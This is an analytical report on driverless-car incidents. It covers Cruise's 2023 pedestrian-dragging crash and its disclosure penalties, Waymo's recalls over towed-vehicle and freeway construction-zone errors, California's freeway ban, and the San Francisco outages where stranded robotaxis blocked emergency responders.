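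Cruise published its range without the calculation behind it, and the crash record alone can't narrow that range. One event in about 5 million miles is statistically compatible with a true rate anywhere from one in 900,000 miles to one in 200 million (a 95% confidence interval). Cruise's estimate lies within those limits, towards the low-risk end. The observed rate is twice the worst case Cruise gave, though a single event is very weak evidence of a rate.

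The harm from such a defect depends mostly on how far the fleet drives between the first crash and the fix. On 3 October, Cruise's engineering and safety teams asked whether to ground the fleet until they had a quick software fix. Vogt and the chief operating officer, Gil West, decided that the data did not justify grounding it, given the cars' overall safety record. Vogt reportedly called the crash an "edge case", an extremely rare event.

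The fleet then kept driving for about three weeks. If it covered a million miles in that time (a guess for illustration), the chance of a repeat was between 1% and 10%. By Cruise's later estimate, Vogt's decision carried a moderate risk, but he made it before anyone had an estimate. A fleet that drives a billion miles a year would cover about 66 million miles in 24 days and have between 0.7 and 6.6 further collisions on average. The operator of a larger fleet has to decide faster, because the same delay exposes many more people.

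### How the fleet stopped

The DMV acted first, suspending Cruise's permits for driverless service and driverless testing on 24 October, effective immediately (*DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension*, 2023). Cruise could still test its cars with a safety driver. According to InsideEVs, the department had already asked Cruise to halve its fleet on the road after an incident with a fire truck.

The California DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023) gives two reasons for suspending the driverless service. The department concluded that the cars were not safe for the public, because the second movement indicated that they might not respond properly when a pedestrian was hurt. It also found that Cruise had misrepresented safety information by not disclosing that movement in a meeting the day after the crash.

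The DMV judged the safety of the whole fleet by the behaviour of one car. That is reasonable when the cars share the same software, though it would be unfair to take away every human driver's licence over one person's mistake. Vogt disagreed, and telephoned the DMV's director that morning to ask whether the department wanted to suspend a permit over an accident that a human had led to. A human did cause the first collision, but the DMV based its order on what the car did after the second.

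The order had no force outside California. Cruise's driverless cars in Phoenix had the same defect, and they stopped only when Cruise paused its driverless fleet nationwide on 26 October. In the recall filing, Cruise attributed the pause to its new risk estimate, the DMV's decision and a wish to improve public trust. In an email to NHTSA the day after the pause began, Cruise stressed trust and said that no new incident on the road had prompted the pause.

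Cruise submitted its recall report on 2 November. The official version, Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2023), is dated 7 November and numbered 23E-086. The remedy was an over-the-air software update to the collision detection subsystem. Cruise stated that a car with the update would have stayed still on 2 October. It had already installed the update in its test cars with safety drivers, and NHTSA's *ADS Software May Improperly Respond After a Crash* (2023) records that the driverless cars would get it before they returned to service. The update played no part in stopping the fleet, because the driverless cars were already off the road when Cruise filed the recall.

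### What Cruise told the regulators

The defect showed only in the last seconds of the crash. The video up to the robotaxi's first stop showed a human driver hitting a pedestrian and the robotaxi braking hard but too late, with no sign of a fault in the rest of the fleet.

At 3:45 a.m. on 3 October, Matthew Wood, Cruise's director of systems integrity, posted in an internal chat that the car had moved again after the impact. More than 100 employees had received this information before that day's meetings with officials. Quinn Emanuel found that Cruise planned to play a 45-second video of the whole crash and wait for questions. Notes from a preparatory meeting describe the movement as the "biggest issue", but nobody raised it with NHTSA or the DMV.

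At the NHTSA meeting, the video kept freezing because of a poor internet connection, and the officials did not see all of it. Cruise sent them the full video that afternoon. Accounts differ on how much of the video was shown at the DMV meeting an hour later. The DMV says that the footage ended with the first stop, and that the department learned of the second movement from another agency. Most of the Cruise employees who could remember the meeting told Quinn Emanuel that they had shown the full video, though one agreed with the DMV. An examination of Wood's computer did not establish which account was correct.

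Quinn Emanuel concluded that Cruise had most likely tried to show the DMV the full video, and that connection problems had probably kept the DMV from seeing the end. The firm did not interview any regulators, so it relied mainly on documents and the memories of Cruise's own staff. It also considered the dispute irrelevant, because Cruise should have described the dragging aloud. Later that afternoon, officials from the city's transport, police and fire departments watched the video without interruptions. They asked about the second movement, and Cruise confirmed it. This supports Cruise's claim that it had no plan to hide the dragging from everyone, but it also shows how much Cruise's disclosure depended on a working connection.

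Cruise's contact with the CPUC led to a similar dispute. An employee who phoned the commission on 3 October did not mention the dragging but says he offered to show the video. The CPUC analyst who took the call denied in a sworn declaration that the employee had made this offer. Some internal Cruise messages, written before the dispute began, support the employee's account. The commission received the video on 19 October, after asking for it.

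Cruise was even less open with journalists. Its staff showed them a video that ended at the moment of impact, and told several that the car had stopped immediately after hitting the woman. Staff kept saying this into the afternoon of 3 October, although senior members of the communications team knew by then that it was untrue. The company's leaders were preoccupied with early news reports that had blamed the robotaxi and left out the Nissan.

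### Findings and penalties

Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership, bad judgment, a lack of coordination and an "us versus them" attitude toward regulators. It found that the evidence did not establish an intent to mislead regulators. It argued, among other things, that Cruise was unlikely to have sent the full video to NHTSA within hours if it had wanted to hide the dragging from the DMV. Cruise accepted the findings and apologised. Vogt and several other senior people left the company.

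NHTSA requires companies to describe what happened before, during and after a crash. Cruise's written report of 3 October left out the dragging, and so did an update a week later. The paralegal who drafted the first report told Quinn Emanuel that he did not know then that the car had moved again. In November 2024, Cruise admitted to providing a false record with the intent to impede, obstruct or influence a federal investigation, according to *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office. Cruise agreed to pay $500,000, and federal prosecutors agreed to defer the case for three years.

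The admission is hard to reconcile with Quinn Emanuel's finding about intent, but they could both be correct, because Cruise's blog post had applied the finding only to the oral briefings of 3 October and the criminal charge concerned the written report. A company may also admit to a charge because a trial would cost it more. But the admission came later and has legal force, so on the written report it deserves more weight than an internal review that Cruise and GM commissioned.

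In June 2024 the CPUC fined Cruise the maximum of $112,500, or $7,500 for each of the 15 days that Cruise withheld information (Claims Journal, 2024). Cruise had first offered $75,000. That September, Cruise agreed to pay $1.5 million under NHTSA's *Consent Order*. By then it had amended four of its crash reports to add missing details about what the ADS had done. According to the Products Liability Law Reporter, Cruise maintained that it had reviewed its reports reasonably and in good faith.

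The three penalties total about $2.1 million, and all of them concern what Cruise disclosed rather than the defect itself. Cruise paid the injured woman $8 million, according to SFist's *Cruise Fined $112,500 by CPUC Over Pedestrian-Dragging Incident, But Avoids Independent Investigation* (2024).

NHTSA had opened a separate investigation on 16 October 2023 into whether Cruise's cars were careful enough around pedestrians. The agency reviewed 1,113 reports of conflicts with pedestrians and found five collisions, three of which caused injuries. In all five, the car had tried to avoid the person. According to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025), the agency closed the case in January 2025 because the recall had addressed the defect and Cruise no longer had any driverless software on public roads.

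## The same mistake by several cars: Waymo in Phoenix and the Bay Area

On 11 December 2023, two driverless Waymo cars in Phoenix hit the same pickup truck within minutes of each other. Like Cruise's cars, they shared a latent software defect, but in Phoenix two cars encountered the condition that triggered it instead of one. In 2026, a larger group of Waymo cars made the same mistake as each other when they drove into closed freeway lanes, including seven cars on a single day.

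### One towed pickup, two collisions

A tow truck was pulling a pickup backwards along the shared center turn lane, which is not meant for through traffic. The pickup hung at an angle and stuck out into the traffic lane on the right. A Waymo came up from behind in that lane and hit the pickup with its front left side. The tow truck did not stop, and several minutes later a second Waymo caught up and hit the pickup too, according to the recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024). Both collisions happened at low relative speed and injured nobody. Waymo's blog post *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024) adds that neither Waymo had riders and that the damage was minor.

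A towed vehicle normally follows in line behind the truck. This pickup was being towed backwards, so its front wheels, which steer, were at the back, and they were turned to one side. As a result, the pickup pointed at a constant angle to its direction of travel. Waymo found that this mismatch had made the software predict the pickup's movement wrongly. The company has not published the prediction, but software that expects vehicles to move roughly where they point might have predicted that the pickup was about to leave the lane, which would have made braking seem unnecessary.

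In the filing, Waymo called such a combination of vehicles "exceptionally rare". Two collisions within a few minutes are consistent with that, because both involved the same tow truck. Once the truck was driving around the area where Waymo's cars work, a second encounter was no longer unlikely, and the second car had the same error as the first. The second collision is therefore little evidence of how often people tow pickups this way, but strong evidence that the first did not come from something peculiar to one car, such as a dirty sensor.

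Waymo does not mention warning other cars in the minutes between the collisions. A warning might have prevented the second one, but someone at the company would have had to notice a light bump, understand it and track a moving tow truck within those few minutes.

Waymo told the Phoenix police and Arizona's Department of Public Safety about the collisions the same day, and NHTSA four days later. It began installing corrected software on 20 December and finished on 12 January 2024. After several more conversations with NHTSA, it filed a recall for the old software in February. NHTSA (2024) confirmed that the old software had been on 444 cars and that all of them already had the corrected version.

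### Ramp signs in Phoenix, cones in the Bay Area

Waymo began offering freeway rides to the public in November 2025, after years of driving on California's freeways without public passengers, according to *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026). By May 2026, it had recorded 13 cases of its cars entering closed construction zones. The main account of these cases is NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), a recall filing that Waymo updated on 2 July.

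The first six entries are incidents in Phoenix, one on Saturday 11 April and five on Sunday 19 April. In each, a Waymo drove past ramp closure signs and into a planned construction zone. On 20 April Waymo's Field Safety Committee began a series of meetings about these incidents. It restricted freeway driving until the company had taken operational measures to make the cars more aware of closures and better at responding to them.

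The meetings started nine days after the first entry and one day after the other five. An earlier review might have prevented those five. However, Waymo has not disclosed when it learned of the first entry, and a single car missing a sign could easily look like an isolated error.

On Monday 18 May, seven Waymos in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane next to theirs and into lanes with active construction. *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall* (Barmann, 2026) reproduces a passenger's X post, dated 19 May, that probably describes one of these rides, though nobody has confirmed this. The passenger wrote that the car "blasted through cones", swerved around huge trucks and sped away from the police. The Next Web's *Waymo issues its sixth recall after robotaxis drove into highway construction zones* mentions that Waymo offered three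 free rides to a rider who had expected to die.

The April measures did not prevent the May entries. They may not have covered the Bay Area, since Waymo does not specify where it applied them. They may also have been the wrong kind of measure. A list of planned closures can keep a car off a closed ramp, but it does little to stop a car on an open part of the freeway from changing lanes through a row of cones. Waymo's first fix for the honking was similarly limited, apparently working in the parking lot but not in the street outside.

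The committee restricted freeway driving again on 19 May. This time Waymo took its cars off the freeways in the Bay Area, Los Angeles, Phoenix and Miami (SFist, 2026).

### The two causes Waymo gives

According to Waymo, the software gave too much priority to avoiding "other freeway hazards", failed to recognise the construction zone, or did both. It is unclear from this which cause applied to each of the seven cars in the Bay Area. For Phoenix, Waymo mentions only the failure to recognise the closure.

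To recognise a closure, the software has to detect the sign or cones, work out which lane or ramp they close, and override the map, which still shows that lane or ramp as open. If it makes a mistake at any of these steps, the car treats the closed lane as open and drives in it at normal freeway speed.

A car can enter a closed lane even when its software has recognised that the lane is closed, if the software's priorities are wrong. The software constantly compares possible paths, most of which have some drawback. A simple method is to give each path a penalty for each drawback and choose the path with the lowest total. Suppose a truck ahead brakes hard while the lane on the other side of the cones is empty. The penalties in the table are invented.

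| What the software does | Penalty for staying behind the truck | Penalty for driving between the cones | Path chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does not recognise the closure | 10 | 2 | Between the cones |
| Recognises it but ranks it too low | 10 | 6 | Between the cones |
| Recognises it and ranks it correctly | 10 | 50 | Behind the truck |

The two causes can also combine. If the software is uncertain whether a lane is closed, it may reduce the penalty for driving through the cones, and a fairly minor hazard is then enough to make the car do so. Waymo has not published how its software weighs such choices. It may not use explicit penalties at all, but any system that has to choose between two risks can rank them wrongly.

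Waymo's cars had made a similar mistake with school buses. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo explains that its software included features to keep the cars from holding up priority vehicles such as buses. A car that had stopped for a school bus could drive on while the bus's lights were still flashing, because the software had determined that the car might be in the bus's way. In both recalls, the software wrongly ranked a sensible aim, such as not blocking a bus or avoiding a freeway hazard, above a more important one.

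### Why one closure can catch car after car

A closure usually stays in place for hours, and every Waymo that arrives during that time meets the same signs and cones using the same software and map. If the layout misleads one car, it will probably mislead many of the others. The towed pickup in Phoenix misled cars for several minutes, and a closed freeway lane can do so all night.

A hypothetical example shows how strong the effect can be. Suppose the software misreads one closure in 100, and each car that reaches a misread closure has a 70% chance of driving in. Cars handle the other 99 correctly, so a car's average chance of driving into a closure is 0.7%. Now suppose ten cars pass each closure. If they failed independently at that average rate, seven or more would drive into the same closure about once in 10 trillion closures. Because all the failures occur at the misread closures, it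 happens about once in 154. After one car has driven in, the next has a 70% chance of doing the same, a hundred times the average.

The dates also point to a shared trigger. From 11 April to 18 May there were 13 entries in 38 days, about one every three days. If they had been independent and spread evenly, a day with seven or more would occur about once in 12 million days. Some bunching would happen anyway because some days have more closures and more cars, but that could hardly account for this much bunching.

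Waymo does not name the freeway or give the number of work sites, so it is unclear whether all seven cars entered the same closure. Several crews may have set out their cones in the same way that night, and the software could have misread each site. In that case, the cars would still have failed for the same reason, because the same type of layout would have triggered each error.

The mention of "other freeway hazards" is harder to explain. A truck that brakes hard is gone a few seconds later, so it could not make seven cars drive through the cones unless they were close together. Either the hazard lasted, as a narrow lane or slow construction trucks would, or each car met a different hazard and the software overreacted to all of them. Some cars may also have reacted to one another, since a Waymo that saw another vehicle drive between the cones might treat this as a sign that the lane was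 open, as human drivers sometimes do. Nobody has published evidence for this, and it isn't needed to explain the entries, because a Waymo would probably have made the same mistake alone, as one apparently did on 11 April.

### What the filing leaves out

The most important omission is how much time passed between the cars' entries. If they entered over several hours, Waymo had time to learn of the first entry and direct the others away, but nobody could have done that if all seven entered within a minute.

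Suppose Waymo needs 15 minutes to discover an entry and close that stretch of road to its fleet. If a car reaches the closure every two minutes, eight will arrive before Waymo closes the road to them, compared with two if a car arrives every ten minutes. The number of entries the same defect could cause therefore depends on how quickly the company reacts and how busy the road is.

Waymo could send such a warning as an ordinary route change. In the filing, Waymo doesn't mention any warning on 19 April or 18 May, either from one car to the others or from its staff to the fleet. One may still have gone out, perhaps after the fifth car or the seventh, and prevented further entries.

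Waymo also does not say how many cars passed the same closures correctly. If seven of eight cars entered a closure, the software would nearly always have failed there, but if seven of 500 did, it would rarely have failed, and something else about those seven cars would have mattered, such as a truck beside them.

Several other details are missing too:

- how fast the cars were going, and how far they drove inside the zones
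- whether workers were nearby
- how many of the cars had passengers
- whether any car asked remote assistance for advice, and how each one got out.

Waymo left the federal form's field for the cause of a defect blank and gave its two causes in the defect description and the chronology. It also wrote that it had restricted freeway driving in May because of the seven entries "and other events". It did not describe the other events, so the total of 13 is a minimum.

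### The remedy for 3,871 cars

Waymo's Safety Board, which decides on recalls, first reviewed the problem on 1 June and asked for more information. A week later it decided on a recall, the company's sixth by The Next Web's count. The recall covered 3,871 cars, all those with Waymo's fifth-generation ADS that could drive on freeways without a driver. Waymo estimated that every one of them had the defect. (The Machine Record gives the same figure for the recalls of November 2026, so it may have taken it from this earlier filing.)

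NHTSA's *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026), a letter of 17 June acknowledging the recall, described the remedy as still under development. Waymo states in the updated filing that it had begun installing the remedy on 16 June. The letter was a reply to a report of 12 June, which probably explains the difference. By 29 June, all of Waymo's cars that could drive without a human had the new software.

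The software addresses both causes. It is better at recognising freeway construction zones, and it gives them more weight relative to other hazards. It also slows a car that may already be inside a zone. If the first two changes fail to keep a car out, the third should still prevent it from passing workers at freeway speed, provided that the software detects the zone once the car is in it.

Waymo also improved its methods for identifying planned closures and keeping cars out of them, and it gave remote assistance staff more ways to help a car that has entered one.

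Accounts of when Waymo returned to freeways differ by about a month. According to the filing, Waymo began resuming freeway operations on 25 June, four days before the last cars received the remedy. But Holt (2026), in *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*, reported the restart on 29 July. Barmann reports that service resumed first in Phoenix, with the Bay Area and Los Angeles to follow within days. Waymo probably used the weeks in between to drive on freeways without public passengers, though it has not explained the gap. For the public, the pause lasted about ten weeks.

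### Burlingame, 5 November 2026

On 5 November, a little over three months after the freeway rides resumed, three Waymos drove into an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. Potter gives the date in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. According to The Machine Record's summary, the cars entered on separate occasions, but the DMV describes one incident at one closure. The DMV's account is better evidence because it comes from the agency itself. Both could be right if the cars arrived minutes or hours apart that day. Either way, the three entries were probably closer together than the summary suggests, and more like those of 18 May.

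All three cars should have had the June remedy or something newer. It's unclear why the remedy failed, and neither Waymo nor the DMV has published a cause for these three entries. The closure may have had a layout that the engineers had not tested, a later software release may have weakened the remedy, or the list of planned closures may have been incomplete.

The remedy may have helped, even though the problem recurred. Waymo's cars made at least 13 known entries in the roughly six months between the start of public freeway rides and the May pause, and three in the about three months after the rides resumed. The monthly rate fell by more than half while the fleet was growing.

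Cars that enter closures on the same day are not independent evidence, just as the two that hit the pickup were not. Counting days with entries instead of cars gives three in the six months before the pause and one in the three months after it. This is a much smaller improvement than the count of cars suggests, and with only four such days it could easily be chance. The figures for the later period may also be incomplete, because they come from the DMV's account of two incidents in the Bay Area and not from a full list. Waymo could show whether its cars improved by publishing how many closures they passed correctly in each period.

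On 6 November, a Waymo on Interstate 280 in San Francisco tried to pass California Highway Patrol cars that were running a traffic break, in which police drive slowly across the lanes to hold back the vehicles behind them. In a widely shared video, an officer swerves in front of the Waymo to slow it down. Only one car was involved, and there was no construction zone. The June software improved the response to emergency vehicles, but according to the filing, only when the car detects that it may be in a construction zone, so the remedy was not designed for this situation.

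### The DMV's freeway restriction

The DMV restricted Waymo's permits on 11 November, six days after the Burlingame entries, but the order became public only on 17 November. It bars Waymo from running or testing driverless cars on any freeway in California. The restriction covers both of its driverless permits, for public service and for testing, according to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). Waymo may still carry passengers on other streets, and Paoletto reports that it plans to continue freeway tests with a trained specialist in the car.

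The DMV found that Waymo's driverless freeway driving posed "an imminent hazard to public safety", citing the cars' repeated entries into zones where construction workers, vehicles and equipment were present. Jonathan Groveman, a DMV spokesperson, told KQED that the traffic break had also contributed (*'Hazard to Public Safety'*, 2026). He stressed that both incidents came after the restrictions and corrective actions that followed the entries of 18 May.

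The repetition is the strongest part of the DMV's case. After May, Waymo could argue that it had found the causes and corrected them in every car, but Burlingame gave the department reason to doubt either the diagnosis or the correction for every car with the same software. The order is much narrower than the DMV's 2023 suspension of all Cruise's driverless service. The narrower scope is reasonable because the known entries all happened on freeways, where cars drive faster and a mistake near workers is more dangerous.

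Waymo replied that the encounters on Route 101 involved no injuries or collisions, and that it was working with the DMV and other officials to resume freeway driving. Potter reports that it also called the episodes "largely isolated incidents". The lack of injuries and collisions is relevant but limited evidence, since a car that passes a road crew without hitting anyone may have done so by luck. "Largely isolated" is hard to accept for the construction zones, because Waymo's cars had made at least 16 known entries by November, 15 of them on three days. The description fits the traffic break better, as far as anyone outside the company can tell.

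Waymo paused freeway driving in its other markets too, although the DMV's order did not apply there. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) lists the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin as the areas where the cars had used freeways. Riders in Phoenix lost their freeway trips again, this time after mistakes in California. The pause makes sense because the cars share software, so a closure in Phoenix could lead to the same mistakes as the one near Burlingame. Waymo has not said what day the wider pause began, so its cars may have kept using freeways in other states for some days after 5 November.

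To have the restriction lifted, Waymo must give the DMV evidence that its cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other situations within their operating limits. The DMV will then review the corrective measures but has set no timetable.

A month without a bad day would be weak evidence that anything had changed. Before the May pause, there was about one bad day every two months. If bad days still came at random at that rate, about 61% of months would have none, and the chance of six clean months in a row would be about 5%. These figures assume as much freeway driving as before, but Waymo can now drive on California's freeways only with a specialist aboard, and it will probably drive far fewer miles there. Much of the evidence will therefore have to come from simulations and tests at staged closures, with many different arrangements of cones and signs.

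The restriction apparently still stood in early December 2026. On 25 November, five days after Waymo filed its new recall over closed freeway lanes, *California Bans Waymo From Freeways As Mishaps Stack Up* (Kenney, 2026) described both the ban and the nationwide pause. There have been no reports since then that either has ended.

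## When stopping is safe for one car and harmful for a city

The Waymos that drove into closed freeway lanes kept going when they should have stopped. Robotaxi designers try to prevent such mistakes by making the car stop whenever its software is uncertain. This usually works well for one car on a city street. The drivers behind it lose a minute or two going round it, and a stationary car with its hazard lights on seldom hurts anyone, as NHTSA's review of Cruise's immobilised cars indicated.

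The precaution rests on a comparison. Let p be the probability that moving on injures someone, H the harm of that injury, and c the cost of the stop to everyone else. The car should stop if

pH > c

The value of c grows with the number of stopped cars, because people normally get past a blocked street by taking another one. An engineer can treat c as small and fixed only when considering one car at a time. Suppose a district has 1,000 blocks of street, and each stopped car completely blocks a different one, chosen at random. An ambulance can take either of two separate routes, each 20 blocks long.

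| Stopped cars | Chance that the first route is blocked | Chance that both routes are blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0% |
| 10 | 18% | 3% |
| 50 | 65% | 41% |
| 100 | 88% | 78% |

Going from 10 stopped cars to 100 makes it about 25 times as likely that the ambulance has no clear route. The percentages are too high for most real streets, where a fire engine can often squeeze past one car. But real robotaxis tend to bunch at junctions and on main roads, which makes a blocked route more likely than random placement would.

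Where cars stop matters as well as how many stop. A single Waymo in Austin blocked a street that first responders were trying to use during a mass shooting, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* (2026).

### Fire engines, ambulances and buses in the blackout

In the San Francisco blackout of 20 December 2025, hundreds of Waymos needed help on the same evening and waited at dark traffic signals for remote staff who had fallen behind. Most of the evidence about the effects comes from a February 2026 filing to the CPUC by SFMTA and the city's fire, police and emergency management departments.

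The city counted 42 reported incidents between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. The count is fairly strict because SFMTA merged repeated reports of the same incident and left out complaints that gave no location. It attributes 32 incidents to calls to the 311 city services line, seven to 911 calls, three to fire department leaders and three to transit operators. Those add up to 45, so a few incidents were probably reported through more than one source.

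Fire department records show three cases in which a Waymo got in the way of an emergency response. The first was at the burning substation, where firefighters had to move a car to make room for the units behind them.

At 5:14 p.m., dispatchers sent an ambulance towards Natoma and 7th streets, and a disabled Waymo stopped it on the way. City staff called Waymo at 5:28 to have the car moved, and again at 5:55 to ask when a field team would arrive. The ambulance reached its destination 40 minutes late. SFMTA did not report what happened to the patient.

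The third case was a fire near Grant Avenue and Saint Louis Alley. The first unit arrived at 5:36 p.m., four minutes after the call, but a Waymo blocking all of Grant Avenue at Sacramento Street held up another unit. The city had already asked robotaxi companies twice, in "avoid the area" messages, to keep their cars away. At 5:53, a dispatcher was still on hold with Waymo.

The fire department received 801 calls in the 24 hours from 8 a.m. that day, compared with 507 on an average day. The three known cases therefore affected fewer than one call in 250. However, the harm depends on which call a stopped car delays, because a patient in cardiac arrest cannot wait 40 minutes.

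In seven of the 42 incidents, an immobilised Waymo blocked a vehicle run by Muni, the city's public transit service. One of these vehicles was delayed by 41 minutes. Such a delay affects everyone aboard and the people waiting at later stops, whereas a car stuck behind the same Waymo may have one person in it.

### The hotline, in June and in December

A robotaxi that blocks a fire crew takes a firefighter away from the emergency. According to SFMTA, the firefighter first tries to direct the car with hand signals. If that fails, the crew speaks to the company through the car's outside speaker and microphone. If the company can't move the car remotely, it can let the firefighter drive it away.

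Dispatchers can also phone Waymo's hotline. On 20 December they made 31 calls totalling two hours and 36 minutes, and one staff member was on the line for 53 minutes. If the total includes that call, the other 30 averaged about three and a half minutes. Dispatchers also received 3,978 calls to 911 that day, compared with the usual 2,785. SFMTA notes that the large majority had nothing to do with driverless cars.

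The hotline had already failed six months earlier. On 8 June 2025, the city activated its Emergency Operations Center and sent the companies several "avoid the area" messages. Dispatchers called Waymo five times, for a total of 38 minutes, without effect, and the company dealt with the problem only after the mayor sent a text. The June calls averaged nearly eight minutes, compared with five in the blackout. Five calls are a small sample, but the hotline seems to have been too slow even without a surge as large as December's.

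Wang reported that at the March 2026 hearing, Sam Cooper, who works on incident response at Waymo, took full responsibility for that evening's "communication gaps." Cooper also said that Waymo now keeps a line of communication open throughout large events. According to SFCTA (2026), Waymo and the city agreed that they relied too heavily on first responders to remove disabled cars.

Complaints continued despite the March promises. After the 4 July traffic jam, Mayor Daniel Lurie wrote to California's transportation secretary that, according to reports, manual overrides for public safety staff "did not work as designed". ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026) quotes the letter. The account is second-hand, but if true, the failure is serious because firefighters rely on the override when nothing else has moved the car.

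### Undercounting and the effects of the outage itself

SFMTA warned that its numbers are too low, because city staff put emergency work ahead of record-keeping. Transit controllers, for example, mentioned more blocked vehicles than anyone wrote down. The agency also warned that the effects of the stranded cars are hard to separate from those of the outage. Dark traffic lights would have slowed buses and ambulances even without robotaxis, and the comparison with the previous Saturday does not correct for this, since the power was on that day.

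The second warning matters more for the citywide congestion than for the ten cases above, in each of which a particular Waymo was in the way of a particular vehicle or crew. Nobody has published how long human drivers blocked the congested streets. Waymo could reduce the uncertainty by disclosing how long its disabled cars obstructed traffic, but SFCTA reports that it declined to do so at the hearing.

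The city and Waymo also disagree about how many cars first responders had to move. SFMTA found at least four incidents in which first responders documented moving cars, and thinks the true number is probably much higher. Waymo told the CPUC that it knew of two cars that first responders had disengaged and moved manually during the "Peak Outage Period".

Both figures could be correct. The city counted until midnight and included driverless cars from any company. It may also have counted cars that a firefighter moved with hand signals, without taking control. I think the city's minimum better reflects how often crews had to deal with a car, while Waymo's figure better reflects how often they had to drive one. The difference is small compared with the roughly 63 cars that needed manual retrieval, most of which Waymo's own staff presumably moved.

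### Should a stop in a traffic lane count as safe?

Bryant Walker Smith thinks part of the problem is the definition of a minimal risk condition, which sets no minimum standard for the stopping place. In his post about the blackout, he writes that he has been pushing for four years to add one.

Smith starts from the fact that a Level 4 system has no human driver to fall back on. He accepts the Level 4 label if a car keeps moving safely while it waits for remote assistance, or reaches a proper minimal risk condition. But if it pauses in an active lane "in a way that a human driver would not", he argues that it fits better in Level 3, where the system drives but a person must be ready to take over. Smith says he does not know what Waymo's system does while it waits.

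The test is less strict than it first sounds because it compares the car with a human driver. People also stop at a dark signal, but they go when their turn comes. A Waymo could pause there for three seconds and still pass, but it would fail if it blocked a street for 20 minutes. A company whose cars often failed the test could improve the software, restrict where the cars drive, or hire enough helpers to keep the pauses short.

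The best reply to Smith is that a car usually has to move to reach a better place, and moving when its software is uncertain can injure people. In October 2023, a Cruise car that had already stopped dragged a pedestrian about 20 feet because its software was programmed to pull over. A floor would encourage pulling over, but the woman would have been better off if the car had stayed in its lane. Moving cars can also hinder emergency crews. The City and County of San Francisco's *Driverless AV Safety and First Responders* (2023) says the fire department had logged about 50 written reports of interference by driverless cars that year by August. It lists five types of interference, and three involve driving, such as entering an emergency scene or nearly hitting firefighters.

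This is a strong argument against a rule that a car must always leave the lane, but Smith proposes something narrower. Under his floor, a car with a broken sensor could still stop in its lane, and the stop would only count against the system's claim to be Level 4. The remaining danger is that engineers who want to keep the label would program cars to pull over more often. An exception after any collision would prevent a repeat of the Cruise case, since that car's software had detected an impact. I think a floor with that exception would be an improvement.

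The definition would still judge each car alone, so it would not solve the problem of many cars stopping at once. Twenty cars could each have a good reason to stop and together close a district. Smith and Matt Wansley have therefore also called for emergency planning that allows for lost communications, overwhelmed remote assistants and retrieval crews, and roads blocked by the cars themselves. SFMTA similarly asked the CPUC to require emergency plans that grow with the size of the fleet and that companies test in exercises with city agencies. Congress may add its own requirements. *Federal lawmaker steps in after S.F. Waymo fiascos* (Pho, 2026) reports on proposed federal standards that would, on paper, keep robotaxis from blocking first responders.

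### Gridlock and flat batteries, 4 July 2026

More than 100,000 people came to the north of San Francisco on 4 July 2026 for fireworks launched from the Golden Gate Bridge. Dozens of Waymos got stuck among them, but Waymo declined to give a total. KQED's *SF Supervisor to Launch Inquiry on Waymo's July Fourth Traffic Meltdown* (2026) reports in a photo caption that more than 30 were in the only parking area for the show. A witness, Jermaine Ellis, saw about 20, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026). A long line of Waymos also blocked Edie Road, a connecting road in the Presidio. These groups may overlap, so they can't simply be added up.

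Congestion was the main cause. By 9 p.m., 66% of Uber's drivers in the Presidio were moving at 10 miles per hour or less, which Uber counts as gridlock, according to the San Francisco Chronicle (cited in Barmann, 2026, *Uber Is Blaming Waymo For July 4th Traffic Fiasco In SF*). Uber, a Waymo competitor, used the figures to argue that a few obstructions can jam an area with few ways in and out, but they also show that most of its own human drivers were barely moving. SFMTA's Viktoriya Wise said that the transport system could not handle so many people. *Lack of Good Transit Is the Real Culprit* (2026), a Streetsblog SF op-ed, also puts most of the blame on the transport system. Rafael Mandelman, president of the Board of Supervisors, called the stalled Waymos one part of a "stew of bad things".

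The cars' software and their need for remote help probably made the jam worse. Lurie wrote that Waymos had trouble with the growing traffic and crowds even before the fireworks began, and later got stuck in travel lanes and trapped Muni shuttles. KQED's *San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State* (2026) also quotes Sam Gebler, president of the firefighters' union, as saying that if the first robotaxi in a long line doesn't know what to do, "the rest turn into paperweights". Many people lost phone service that night, which may have cut some cars off from remote assistance. Philip Koopman told ABC7 that Waymo has only a few dozen remote assistants, too few if 100 cars get stuck at once.

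It is hard to say how many Waymos were stuck because of their software and how many because of traffic. Waymo told KQED that many drove away once the congestion cleared. Those cars had mostly behaved like the human drivers around them and would pass Smith's test.

Others ran out of charge while idling and needed a tow. Waymo has not disclosed how many. An electric car uses fairly little power while stationary, so these cars' batteries were probably already low when they got stuck in the jam, though their computers and sensors kept drawing power. A car with a flat battery is a worse obstruction than one waiting for remote assistance, because neither a remote assistant nor better software can move it. According to Trock, Waymo staff and the fire department needed several hours to clear the cars.

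Waymo's cars also made the opposite mistake that night, driving on when they should have stopped. One drove over a lit firework with Rose Peterson and her fiancé inside, and an empty one caught fire. Nobody was hurt. Trock reports that Peterson's car burned too, but ABC7 says it did not. If the city had pressed Waymo to make its cars keep moving no matter what, there might have been more cases like Peterson's.

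For Fleet Week in October, the city instead kept Waymo and Zoox out of all of the Presidio and much of the Marina and the Embarcadero. KQED's *Thinking of Taking Waymo to Fleet Week?* (2026) reports that officials based the decision on lessons from 4 July. Closing an area prevents both kinds of mistake inside it, provided the cars stay out.

### Floodwater, 18 November 2026

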